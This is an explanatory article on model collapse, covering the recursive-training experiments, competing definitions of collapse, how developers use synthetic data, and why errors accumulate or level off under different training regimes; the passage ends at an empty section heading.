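# Whether model collapse matters in practice, given successful training on synthetic data

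## What is model collapse, and what is the dispute about?

Model collapse is the deterioration of generative models that learn from data produced by earlier models. A generative model is a program that produces new text, images or other data resembling its training examples. The worry became widely known in July 2024, when *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024), published in *Nature*, warned that indiscriminate training on model output causes "irreversible defects", with rare content disappearing first. Developers have since trained on large amounts of model-written text, and their models have kept improving. Researchers disagree about what that success proves, partly because they use the word "collapse" in several senses.

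### How training on model output forms a loop

A language model is a probability distribution over sequences of tokens, a token being a unit of text such as a word or a fragment of a word. Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*, a master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, writes the probability of a text of $L$ tokens as a product:

$$p(x_1, x_2, \ldots, x_L) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

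Each factor is the probability of the next token given everything before it. Training on a large collection of text adjusts the model's parameters to give higher probability to the tokens that actually come next. After "The capital of France is", nearly all texts continue the same way, and a trained model puts almost all its probability on one word. After "The best way to spend a Sunday is", texts continue in many ways, and a good model spreads its probability in roughly the same proportions as the training data. The most common continuation is the mode of that distribution, and the many uncommon ones make up its tail. The software generates text by drawing a token from the distribution, appending it to the text and repeating.

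A common score for such a model is perplexity. A perplexity of 34 means the model's predictions of the next token are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 34 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

Synthetic data is training data generated by a model rather than recorded from people. In distillation, one model is trained on the outputs or output probabilities of another, usually to pass on the abilities of a strong model to a smaller one. In rephrasing, a milder practice, a model rewrites human text, so the content still comes from the source. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote all of TinyStories, a dataset of 470 million tokens of simple children's stories. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained models of 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, and the models produced coherent stories.

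Developers also collect synthetic data unintentionally. Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, found images from several earlier image generators in LAION-5B, a web-scale dataset used to train new ones. If the new generators' images are also posted online and collected for the next dataset, the process becomes a loop. The first model learns from human data, and each later model learns from the output of the one before it. In the replace regime, each later model trains only on the newest output, while in the accumulate regime it also trains on all the earlier data, including the original human data.

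Rare content can disappear in this loop through random sampling alone, even if the model is perfect. Suppose one of 1,000 documents expresses a certain opinion, and a model that reproduces the proportions exactly generates 1,000 new documents. The chance that none of them contains the opinion is $(1 - 1/1000)^{1000}$, or about 37 percent. For an opinion found in three documents the chance is about 5 percent, and for one found in thirty it is practically zero. But the count also drifts from round to round, so three documents may become one and then none. In this simple model, an opinion that has dropped out cannot return. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) proved in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that, for discrete distributions, the time until a word disappears grows roughly in proportion to how often it occurred in the original corpus.

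Real models add other errors to this sampling error. Shumailov and colleagues distinguish limits on what a model can express, such as fitting a single bell curve to data with two peaks, from limits of the training procedure, which would remain even with unlimited data. These errors can lessen collapse or worsen it. A neural network gives some probability to sentences that weren't in its training data, so the probability of a missing opinion need not fall to exactly zero, but the network can also produce sentences that no human source would contain.

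People who generate data also tend to prefer typical, good-looking samples to ones that reflect the model's full range of outputs. Selecting such samples is a form of sharpening, which is any step that makes common outputs more common and rare ones rarer. Alemohammad and colleagues showed its effect on image generators that learned handwritten digits only from their predecessors' output. Without sharpening, the digits were illegible by the tenth generation. Sharpening kept them realistic, but the variety of handwriting shrank until the models produced little more than one version of each digit.

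### The experiment behind the worry

In their language experiment, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125M, a small model from Meta with 125 million parameters, on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text. (Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model on a smaller dataset.) The model's mean perplexity on this material fell from 115 to 34, so it had learned the task. The researchers then cut the training text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64. Together, the continuations made an artificial dataset the same size as the original. A model that made no errors would have reproduced wikitext2. The researchers trained the next generation on the artificial dataset, used it to produce another in the same way, and repeated the process up to generation 9. They ran each experiment five times with different random seeds.

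In one version, they kept none of the original data. Later generations still learned part of the task but did worse on real text, a loss the article reports as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". (The starting point of 20 does not match the mean of 34 given earlier for the model trained on real text.) In the other version, they mixed a random 10 percent of the original data into each generation's training data, and performance degraded only slightly. Keeping some human data has been the standard proposed remedy ever since, according to *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025).

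The text samples became better known than the numbers. Given a passage about the building of English church towers, the generation 0 model wrote about Perpendicular Revival architecture but muddled the dates. By generation 5 the continuation was a list of languages, and by generation 9 it was about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Such repetition is a familiar fault of text generators, so the team tried penalising repeated phrases, but perplexity doubled.

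The first model, which was trained on real Wikipedia text, was also used to score the text that later models generated. Over the generations, more and more of the output was typical text that the first model rated as highly probable. But a long tail of new errors also appeared, made up of sequences that the first model would never have produced.

Shumailov and colleagues distinguish early from late model collapse. In early collapse, a model begins to lose information about the tails of the distribution. In late collapse, it converges to a distribution that bears little resemblance to the original, often with much less variance. The jackrabbit text is an example of late collapse, and it is obviously wrong. Early collapse is harder to notice because, in Ott's account, rare patterns fade while average performance appears stable.

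The experiment is a limited model of what large developers do. OPT-125M is tiny, and Shumailov and colleagues only fine-tuned it, to save energy and money, whereas large developers train their flagship models from scratch. They call the result a proof of concept. They also generated text with a five-way beam search, which keeps the five most probable partial continuations at every step. This is a form of sharpening, so the drift towards typical text reflects the decoding method as well as the repeated training of each model on the previous one's output.

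### Population risk, tail risk and eight definitions

Whether such a result counts as collapse depends on what one measures. The commonest quantity is population risk, the expected loss over all real data. If $P$ is the distribution of real data, $f_t$ the model of generation $t$ and $\ell$ the loss, then

$$R(f_t) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\,[\ell(f_t(x))]$$

Tail risk is the same expectation over rare data only:

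$$R_{\text{tail}}(f_t) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\,[\ell(f_t(x)) \mid x \in \text{Tail}(P)]$$

$\text{Tail}(P)$ stands for real data with low probability, and a researcher has to decide how low. If the tail makes up a share $\pi$ of the data, population risk equals $(1-\pi)$ times the risk on common data plus $\pi$ times the tail risk. With a tail of 1 percent, a one-unit rise in tail risk adds only 0.01 to population risk, and a drop of about 0.01 in the risk on common data cancels it.

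*Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan et al., 2025) identifies eight definitions of model collapse in a manual review of 28 publications. Many of the publications did not explicitly state a definition, and some switched between several. The eight definitions fall into three loose groups.

| Family | Definition | Collapse has occurred when |
|---|---|---|
| Population risk gets worse | Catastrophic increase | the risk rises fast and steeply (authors often leave open how steeply) |
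| | Any increase | the risk is higher than with real data alone |
| | Divergence | the risk grows without bound over the generations |
| The distribution changes shape | Collapsing variance | variance tends to zero and all output approaches a single point |
| | Lost or merged peaks | whole clusters of real data vanish or blur into one another |
| | Lost tail | the model handles common cases and fails on rare ones |
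| | Hallucinated data | the models produce data that the real distribution does not contain |
| More data helps less | Changed scaling law | performance no longer improves with the amount of data as it does on real data |

The paper's grouping is not entirely consistent, because its text also counts the changed scaling law among the changes of shape. In a later version, Schaeffer and colleagues changed their definition of the lost tail from a progressive loss in the process of generating data to any under-representation of rare data caused by synthetic data. A single round of training on synthetic data can be enough to meet the newer definition.

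The definition of collapse can change within a single paper. Schaeffer and colleagues cite the 2023 preprint of the *Nature* article as an example. The preprint defines early collapse as the loss of a distribution's tails and late collapse as the merging of its peaks, but it then proves a theorem about divergence. In the theorem, each generation refits a bell curve to a fixed number of samples from the last one, and the expected squared distance from the original distribution grows without bound. The curve's spread does shrink to zero, and the tails vanish with it, but the distance keeps growing because sampling errors add up and the mean drifts away from its starting point.

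They also reinterpret the OPT-125M result. In the preprint's version, perplexity first rises, then falls back to a plateau 12.5 to 50 percent above the first model's. This is not divergence, and they see no loss of peaks or tails either. They count only the never-before-seen sequences as a form of collapse, namely hallucinated data. They seem to rule out a loss of tails too quickly, because losing rare content would also shift the output towards text to which the first model assigns high probability, as happens here. However, a histogram of perplexities cannot show which content has gone.

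Others have since proposed further definitions. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that population risk is of limited use because it averages over many imaginary training histories, while a developer carries out only one. It proposes defining collapse as the fitted parameters ending up at least some fixed distance from the true ones with a probability that tends to one. According to *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025), the field still had no general definition as of December 2025.

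### One figure, two verdicts

Alemohammad and colleagues trained a succession of StyleGAN2 image generators on photographs of faces. In one setup, each generation learned from a fixed set of real photographs together with images from earlier generations. The researchers measured the gap between generated and real images by the Fréchet inception distance, which compares statistical features of the two sets and is lower when they match more closely. Schaeffer and colleagues read the resulting plot as showing that the distance doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off.

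Alemohammad and colleagues concluded that fixed real data "only delays the inevitable degradation" of the models. Gerstgrasser and colleagues reprinted the figure in an appendix and concluded instead that accumulating data "avoids model collapse and does not merely delay it". Alemohammad and colleagues counted any increase in the distance as degradation, whereas Gerstgrasser and colleagues, in their theoretical work, reserve the word "collapse" for error that grows without bound. The curve in the figure doubles and then flattens, so it meets only the first definition.

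Agreeing on what the word means would not have settled the whole dispute. The curves cover fewer than ten generations, too few to establish either inevitable decline or a permanent plateau. The figure also plots recall, a measure of diversity, and its caption reports that both quality and diversity fell, though more slowly than without real data. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024), a follow-up from the first team, calls the disorder "mitigated", but not prevented, when results plateau at a level worse than the first generation's.

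### The value-relevant tail

Gerstgrasser and colleagues ran their own face experiment with a simpler kind of image generator and about 200,000 photographs of celebrities. When data accumulated, the error grew much more slowly than when each generation's output replaced the last. The generated faces still varied in major ways, such as gender, but no longer seemed to include glasses and accessories, although the model could still reproduce glasses accurately when given a photograph of someone wearing them.

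The stakes are low in the glasses example. The value-relevant tail is the rare content that bears on what people care about, such as minority moral views and rare cases in which the usual answer does harm. Most medical writing, for example, treats a patient whose brain has irreversibly stopped functioning as dead, even while a ventilator keeps the heart beating. Some Orthodox Jewish authorities, among others, hold that such a patient is alive and that removing the organs is killing. A family that asks a model about organ donation may need to know about this position and the reasons for it. Similarly, "Drink plenty of water" is sound advice for nearly everybody in a heatwave, but it is dangerous for some people with advanced heart or kidney failure whose doctors have limited their fluids. A model that has lost this exception will still do very well on almost any sample of questions about hot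 weather.

"Rare" here means rare in the training data. Millions of people may hold a view that hardly appears in the text a developer collects. Much of the tail is also worthless text, such as misprints, spam and garbled web pages. Tail risk averages over all of it, so the figure could be good even if a model had lost the small part that matters. In the *Nature* article, Shumailov and colleagues give the ethical reason for concern, which is that low-probability events "are often relevant to marginalized groups". Schaeffer and colleagues, who reject much of the alarm, make the same connection. They add that a search company would suffer most from hallucinated facts, while a disadvantaged community would suffer most from the loss of the tail.

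### The two claims

Sceptics claim that successful training on synthetic data shows the threat to be unrealistic. They argue that the alarming experiments discard the human data after each generation, which no developer does, and that the damage stays bounded under better conditions. Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded that the "curse of recursion" may be less dire than earlier work suggested, provided that synthetic data is added to the real data and does not replace it. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) shows theoretically that, in networks of models that learn from one another, collapse comes from contamination by unstable data sources. In such a network, even a model trained only on synthetic data avoids collapse if the model supplying that data draws only on stable sources. On this view, the steady improvement of commercial models is expected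 and is evidence that training on model output does no serious harm.

The opposing claim is that successful training on synthetic data doesn't show whether rare values survive, because benchmarks and average losses mostly reflect common cases. A developer could see every headline metric improve while minority moral views and unusual but important exceptions disappear from the model's output. The claim is about this loss, not about gibberish or failing products. Its defenders need to show that the loss happens in models people use, since it could be possible without any rare value having been lost.

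Researchers don't divide neatly into camps. Schaeffer and colleagues forecast that population risk will neither rise catastrophically nor diverge, and they call it likely unrealistic that synthetic web data will make future models useless. But they also expect real tail data to be lost, "but how many and how quickly is unclear".

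## How much do developers train on synthetic data, and with what results?

Several developers that publish their training recipes report using trillions of tokens of model-written text. Most of it goes into pretraining, the long first stage of training on a very large text collection. Some also goes into post-training, which turns the resulting base model into an assistant. Separating the kinds of synthetic text helps in judging what the success of these models proves, because some kinds carry a great deal of information from outside the model that wrote them and others carry very little.

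### Five ways model-written text enters training

| Use | How the text comes about | What comes from outside the model that writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrased web text | A model rewrites a web page, for example as questions and answers | The facts and opinions on the page, as far as the rewriting keeps them |
| Generated textbooks and exercises | A model writes new material from a topic or a few keywords | The topic and the instructions |
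| Distillation from a stronger model | The stronger model writes answers, and another model learns from them | The questions (for the model that learns, the stronger model's knowledge is new as well) |
| Checked solutions in reinforcement learning | A model attempts problems, and training favours the attempts that pass a check | The problems and the results of the check |
| AI text on the web | People publish model output, and developers collect it along with other pages | The publishers' prompts, edits and choice of what to post |

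*Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (2025), a study by DatologyAI, which sells data curation, centers on the difference between rephrasing existing text and writing from scratch. The company argues that a model writing textbooks from scratch passes on its own biases and gaps in knowledge, which makes this approach susceptible to model collapse. Rephrasing also produces far more text. The latest version of Cosmopedia, an open collection of textbooks, blog posts and stories written by the model Mixtral-8x7B, has about 27 billion tokens, while NVIDIA obtained 1.5 trillion by rephrasing only the best pages of its web collection, Nemotron-CC.

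Developers often distil models made by other companies. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on an open model, describes an NVIDIA dataset of practice questions and worked answers generated with models from the Chinese developers Qwen and DeepSeek. Anyone who distributes a model trained on this dataset must follow the Qwen and DeepSeek licences. Datasets like this one can spread the traits of a few models to many others.

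In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. For mathematics or programming, the score can come from a reference answer or a set of tests. This check adds information the model lacked and filters out fluent nonsense. But it doesn't reward variety, so a model can pass every test with one style of solution.

### Disclosed amounts

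*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) reports that NVIDIA rephrased two trillion tokens for Nemotron-CC. NVIDIA later extended the method from the best web pages to the next quality tier. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), it applied five rewriting prompts to pages from 110 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and obtained another 2.1 trillion tokens. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B model did the rewriting and also translated foreign-language pages into English. After training had begun, NVIDIA found that its quality classifiers were giving high scores to some uninformative translations, such as advertisements.

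DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for Arcee's Trinity models. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) divides them into about 6.5 trillion tokens of rephrased web text, 1 trillion of multilingual text and 800 billion of code, and describes the effort as one of the largest publicly documented. The training mixes contained 10 and 20 trillion tokens, but the synthetic share of the training data can't be calculated from these figures because a developer may discard some generated tokens and repeat others.

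Other developers get synthetic text by reusing such collections. About 70 percent of the 12.5 trillion tokens behind Motif 3 come from NVIDIA's Nemotron releases, according to *Motif 3* (2026). Those releases mix human web pages with synthetic text, so not all of that 70 percent is synthetic. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a model that also takes most of its web text from Nemotron-CC. Its developers left out the large medium-quality tier of ordinary pages and repeated the highest-quality and synthetic tiers several times, which gave synthetic text more weight in training than its size suggests. *It's All Training* (2026) proposes a fully synthetic recipe.

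Some developers use a small amount of synthetic data for a particular purpose. For Nemotron 3.5 Super, NVIDIA had a model translate English web documents into twelve Indic languages. It then allotted 10 percent of a further pretraining run of 100 billion tokens to Indic text, synthetic and natural combined (*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, 2026). Higher shares improved results further, but with diminishing gains. A model learns the languages from the translations, but their subjects and opinions are still those of English web pages.

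DatologyAI lists Kimi K2, Qwen2.5, Grok and GPT-5 among the models whose developers reported substantial use of rephrasing or gains from it, and adds that OpenAI presented synthetic data as a key innovation in GPT-5. But it gives no token counts. For a closed model such as GPT-5, outsiders can't tell from this how much synthetic text OpenAI used, which models wrote it or what share of the training data it made up, so they can't relate the model's abilities to the amount of synthetic data used.

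### AI-generated text on the web

Developers also collect model-written text without intending to. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, examined about 490,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl snapshots taken between January 2021 and July 2026. The researchers used Open Pangram, a program that looks for signs that a model wrote or substantially edited a text. In a random sample of 10,000 pages from July 2026, 10 percent showed such signs.

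Many of those pages are older than ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Among pages published since then, the share was 35 percent, according to Search Engine Journal's *1 In 10 Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Authorship, Pew Reports*. That figure covers only pages with a publication date.

The detector produces both false positives and false negatives, but the early samples give a rough estimate of its false positive rate. In 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT's release, it flagged about 1 percent of .com pages. In early 2026, it flagged 9.4 percent of .com pages, 4.6 percent of .org pages, and about 1 percent of .edu and .gov pages. The increase on .com pages is much too large for false positives to explain.

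AI text's share of training data may differ from its one-tenth share of web pages, because developers filter the pages and weight them by quality. Smoothly written AI text may score well on a quality filter, while a spam filter removes much of the rest. Bestvater and colleagues also measured changes in style in pages published after ChatGPT's release. Between early 2023 and early 2026, em dashes became about twice as frequent, and the pattern "it's not just X, it's Y" became nearly three times as frequent, though it remained rare. The counts include human writing, so they show a change in web text as a whole, which future developers will draw from.

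### Controlled studies of rephrased text

Researchers measure the effect of synthetic data by training otherwise identical models on different data, because a developer's success with a mixed corpus doesn't show what the synthetic part contributed. DatologyAI trained models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters this way. It trained the baseline models on RedPajama, a web collection with minimal filtering, and the others on a mix with 60 percent of its tokens from RedPajama and 40 percent from synthetic text.

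With DatologyAI's own rephrased text, BeyondWeb, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 63.7 percent on 14 benchmarks, 7.1 points above the baseline. It needed only 23.2 billion tokens to match what the baseline achieved with 180 billion. These results probably overstate the benefit of rephrasing, because DatologyAI made BeyondWeb from a high-quality selection of pages in another collection, and some of the gain may come from those better source pages. In a cleaner comparison in the same study, a model rewrote the RedPajama pages themselves as questions and answers. Adding this text raised the average by 1.8 points at both 1 billion and 3 billion parameters.

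Niklaus and colleagues, most at the AI company Hugging Face, generated over a trillion tokens to learn which kinds of rewriting help. In their standard set-up, they trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model from scratch on 21 billion tokens, half of them original web text and half rewritten. Both halves came from the highest-rated pages of FineWeb, a collection of web text. The team averaged each model's scores on 12 benchmarks. These scores are low in absolute terms because the models are small.

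| Training text | Average score (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| FineWeb's highest-rated pages alone | 11.8 |
| DCLM, the best collection of human web text in the study | 13.8 |
| Half rewritten as mathematical word problems with solutions | 15.3 |
| Half rewritten as tables with a question and answer | 14.8 |
| Half rewritten as lists of frequently asked questions | 14.5 |
| Half rewritten as tutorials | 14.3 |
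| Half rewritten in the style of Wikipedia | 13.1 |
| Half rewritten as textbook-like passages of extracted facts | 11.8 |

Almost every rewriting improved on the original pages, but only some beat the best collection of human-written text. Two of the six benchmark categories are mathematics and table reading, which may favour the two top-scoring formats. The researchers used these findings to build FinePhrase, an open dataset of 486 billion rephrased tokens, for as little as a thirtieth of the generation cost of earlier methods.

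The size of the rewriting model made little difference. In the mathematics format, text from the 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 led to a score of 15.3, compared with 14.8 for text from the 27-billion-parameter version. DatologyAI found only marginal gains beyond 3 billion parameters. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, used Meta's Llama 3 models to generate text and found the 70-billion-parameter version no better than the 8-billion-parameter one.

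If a small model's rewriting is as useful as a large one's, most of the benefit must come from the source page and the new format, not the large model's extra knowledge. This favours the sceptics, since it suggests that rephrasing passes on human content and doesn't merely recycle what a model already knows. But an instruction to rewrite a page in Wikipedia's English removes dialect by design, and the benchmarks wouldn't measure that loss because they test knowledge, reading and reasoning.

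### Rephrased text and textbooks compared

Common ways of generating text cut off the tail of a distribution. *A Tale of Tails* (2024) used a simplified theory to predict that models trained on such text would lose the usual relation between more data and better performance, which is the changed-scaling-law definition of collapse. Kang and colleagues examined what happens in practice by training more than 1,000 language models of up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens each.

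Their human text was unfiltered Common Crawl. A 7-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral wrote the synthetic text, which was of three kinds: web pages rewritten in clear, Wikipedia-like English, web pages rewritten as questions and answers, and new textbook chapters on subjects taken from Common Crawl. For models with 1 billion parameters, the researchers fitted a curve to the loss on a varied set of English texts:

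$$\hat{L}(D) = \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

$D$ is the number of training tokens, and $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited data. $B$ and $\beta$ determine how quickly the loss approaches $E$. Harm to scaling would appear as a slower fall in loss or a higher $E$. Curves fitted to runs of up to 100 billion tokens predicted the loss at 200 billion with an average error of 0.41 percent.

| Training text | Loss compared with Common Crawl alone | Collapse, if any increase in loss counts? |
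|---|---|---|
| Only rephrased pages | About the same, with a disadvantage projected for larger models | Not clearly |
| One third rephrased pages | Reaches the same loss 5 to 10 times faster in long runs | No |
| Only textbooks | Notably higher | Yes |
| Two thirds textbooks | Higher | Yes |
| One third textbooks | Lower after about 20 billion tokens | Only in short runs |

The two kinds of synthetic text behaved differently, but Kang and colleagues draw too broad a conclusion about textbook-style text. They conclude that it showed the patterns that the literature on model collapse predicts, whereas rephrased text caused no degradation. Yet a corpus with one third textbooks eventually beat plain web text, and the team's combined fits for data and model size project a lower loss floor for every mixture containing synthetic text than for Common Crawl alone. Pure textbooks may also have done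 poorly simply because textbook chapters resemble few of the test texts, rather than because the tail of the distribution was lost.

The gains should be read with the same caution, because unfiltered Common Crawl is a weak baseline and rewriting a messy page in clear English also cleans it. The team's projections extend to 8 trillion tokens, forty times as many as in the longest run. They also suggest that larger models tolerate less synthetic text. In a finer search, the best share of rephrased text settled at around 30 percent. The study tested only a single generation, in which one model wrote the text and new models trained on it once, so it can't show whether damage would build up over repeated generations.

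Kang and colleagues also compared the vocabularies of their training texts. Common Crawl had the widest range of words, slightly wider than the synthetic text, and its word frequencies were closest to those of the test texts. Words that were frequent in the test texts but rare in training, including some Danish and Turkish words, raised the loss. Yet the best mixtures with synthetic text achieved a lower average loss than Common Crawl. Vocabulary is a crude measure and does not directly reflect values.

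### A large model without synthetic pretraining text

*MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a large model that Microsoft AI chose not to pretrain on synthetic text. The model has about a trillion parameters, 35 billion of them active for any one token. The company pretrained it on 30 trillion tokens of public and licensed human text, then trained it on another 3.55 trillion from the same sources in mid-training, a shorter stage with a more selective mix. The company says it tried to keep AI text out by running its own detector on web pages, inspecting suspicious sites by hand and excluding those with extensive AI content. Language models helped to clean some pages, but they could only keep or delete passages. Some AI text has presumably slipped through.

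Microsoft AI's stated reasons concern later training and control. It believes a model acquires abilities faster by imitating another model, but that the result lacks the "steerability and robustness" that long reinforcement learning requires. The company also prefers simple recipes and data it can trust. It presents these as design principles and does not list the survival of rare content among them. It publishes a breakdown of its data by type of source but withholds the full list of datasets and providers for "privacy, legal, safety, and competitive reasons".

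A corpus of human text can be narrow too. Code makes up 54.6 percent of the pretraining tokens, and general web text 14.9 percent. The developers used a quality model to discard the lowest-scoring 70 percent of general English web pages. The training run used 0.5 trillion of the 8.1 trillion available tokens of general text in other languages. This selection may have removed rare opinions and dialects, even without any model-generated text.

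Before post-training, Microsoft AI compared its base model, which was pretrained without synthetic text, with others on four sets of unseen text covering code, questions and answers, science and mathematics. It measured bits per byte, a form of the loss that can be compared between models with different tokens. Microsoft's model had a loss 0.2 to 1.5 percent lower on all four sets than Kimi K2, a model on DatologyAI's list that is similar in size, with 32 billion of its trillion parameters active. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is larger, did better than both. Developers can evidently build a strong model without synthetic pretraining text. The comparison can't show that such text does harm, because the models also differ in their human data and training methods.

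An earlier experiment at Microsoft AI shows that results from small models may not hold for larger ones. The company compared a science-heavy mixture of training data with a code-heavy one. The science-heavy mixture gave better results on scientific text in small models, but in models with 23 billion active parameters, the code-heavy mixture overtook it about halfway through a run of 20 trillion tokens. The science-heavy mixture drew 11.8 percent of its tokens from two sources of good but repetitive material, compared with 0.3 percent for the code-heavy mixture. Microsoft AI suspects that this lack of diversity mattered only at the larger scale. If so, experiments like those of DatologyAI, Niklaus and Kang could overstate the value of clean but less varied text for the largest models.

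Microsoft AI used a lot of model-generated material after pretraining. Its software generated more than 150 practice environments with 130,000 tasks for learning to use tools, and AI judges supplied some of the scores in reinforcement learning. The company also trained separate specialist models for science and mathematics, for programming and tool use, and for helpfulness and safety. It then distilled the outputs of these three models into a single model, but avoided distilling from other companies' models.

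Microsoft AI also used self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own earlier solutions. The developers collected solutions from a reinforcement learning run and fine-tuned an earlier checkpoint (a saved state of the model) on them. This let them recover from failed runs or carry progress over to a newer base model. About a million solutions were enough. Much larger sets brought little benefit and, the company warns, risked narrowing the model's "output distribution", leaving it less room to explore when reinforcement learning resumes. Solutions from several late checkpoints worked better than solutions from the last one alone, perhaps because they were more varied.

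During self-distillation, Microsoft AI also used a relatively high rate of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. The developers write that this "increases entropy and helps prevent model collapse". Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible tokens, so "collapse" here appears to mean a loss of variety in the model's output, close to the collapsing-variance definition. Microsoft AI thus treats narrowing as a practical problem in post-training, but it does so to keep the model improving. A model can keep enough variety to find new solutions in mathematics and still lose minority moral views.

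### Rising capability and the missing comparison

The best models improved steadily while these practices spread. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks in its Capabilities Index. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150 on the index, and GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scores 167. This rise would be very hard to explain if today's use of synthetic data caused a catastrophic increase in population risk.

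Synthetic data could still cause milder harm that goes unnoticed. Developers also changed their computing budgets, algorithms and reinforcement learning over the same period, so models could have improved even if synthetic data held them back somewhat. It is just as possible that synthetic data helped, and the controlled studies suggest that well-made rephrased text does. Telling these cases apart would require training the same model with and without synthetic data.

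*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports a small comparison of real and synthetic data. The researchers trained the same checkpoint of an 8-billion-parameter model for 10 billion more tokens on real web text, on synthetic questions and answers made from the same documents, or on a mixture of both. Average scores on six benchmarks were 0.440 for real text, 0.441 for synthetic text and 0.439 for the mixture. Real text was slightly better for knowledge and mathematics, so the researchers chose it for their final model. However, the runs began after pretraining, and the benchmarks don't test for minority views or unusual exceptions.

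Published results do not show a loss of measured capability from training on synthetic data. But no one has published tests of rare content on two frontier-scale models that differ only in whether their developer used synthetic text.

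## Why has the collapse seen in experiments not appeared in practice?

No deployed AI system has yet suffered model collapse, according to Live Science's *How can we prevent AI models from cannibalizing themselves*. Sceptics say this is because real training differs from the experiments that produced collapse. Developers keep their old data, collect more human text, and check or filter much of the text models generate.

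Schaeffer and colleagues judge how realistic each experiment is by how well it matches five trends in the pretraining of large models. Computing power grows, datasets grow (Meta used 1.4 trillion tokens for the first Llama and 15 trillion for Llama 3), and data quality improves. Synthetic text accumulates alongside human text without replacing it, and the human share of the total falls. Experiments that delete the human data match these trends poorly.

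### Three training regimes

Suppose a researcher starts with 1,000 human documents, trains the first model on them, and has every model generate 1,000 new documents. The tenth model's training data depends on the regime.

| Regime | How the researcher assembles the next training set | Size of the tenth model's training set | Human documents in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace | Delete everything except the newest model's output | 1,000 | 0 |
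| Accumulate | Add the newest output to everything kept so far | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Accumulate with a fixed budget | Add the newest output to the pool, then draw 1,000 documents from it at random | 1,000 | About 100 |

*Collapse or Thrive?* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) introduced the fixed budget because computing power may not grow as fast as the amount of synthetic text. None of the three regimes adds new human text after the start or filters the synthetic text, and in both respects they are harsher than real training.

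### Why errors add up under replace and level off under accumulate

Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared replace and accumulate in linear regression, where they could calculate the error exactly. The task is to predict a number $y$ from $d$ input numbers $x$. The true rule is $y = x \cdot w^* + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The first model estimates $w^*$ from $T$ examples. It then relabels the same inputs with its own predictions plus fresh noise, and the next model learns from those labels. The test error is the expected squared difference between a model's predictions and the true rule's.

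Let $e_i$ be the estimation error that comes from the noise in generation $i$'s labels. Under replace, each model inherits its predecessor's estimate and adds an error of its own, so the $n$th estimate is $w^* + e_1 + e_2 + \dots + e_n$. The errors are independent and equally large on average, so their expected squares add up:

$$E_{\text{replace}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1} \times n$$

Under accumulate, the second model learns from two batches of equal size. The human batch alone would give the estimate $w^* + e_1$, and the synthetic batch alone would give $w^* + e_1 + e_2$. The model's estimate is the average of the two, $w^* + e_1 + e_2/2$. By generation $n$ the newest batch makes up only $1/n$ of the data, so its error enters with weight $1/n$ and the squared error with weight $1/n^2$:

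$$E_{\text{accumulate}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{i^2} \;\le\; \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1} \times \frac{\pi^2}{6}$$

The sum can never exceed $\pi^2/6$, about 1.64, however many generations follow.

Accumulating data both keeps the human data and enlarges the training set. An intermediate case separates these two effects. The researcher discards the human data but has each model generate a larger synthetic dataset than the previous model did, so that the training set is as large as it would be under accumulation. The error then grows slowly but without limit, with the logarithm of the number of generations.

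| Generation | Replace | Growing dataset, all synthetic | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

The figures give the error as a multiple of the first model's. They support the sceptics on divergence, but they also show that the synthetic data did nothing to reduce the error. After 100 generations under accumulate, the model has a hundred times as much data as the first one and an error 63 percent higher. If all that data had come from the true rule, the error would have fallen to roughly a hundredth of the first model's. Accumulate therefore leads to collapse here if collapse is defined as any increase in population risk, or as a changed scaling law.

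### Experiments with neural networks

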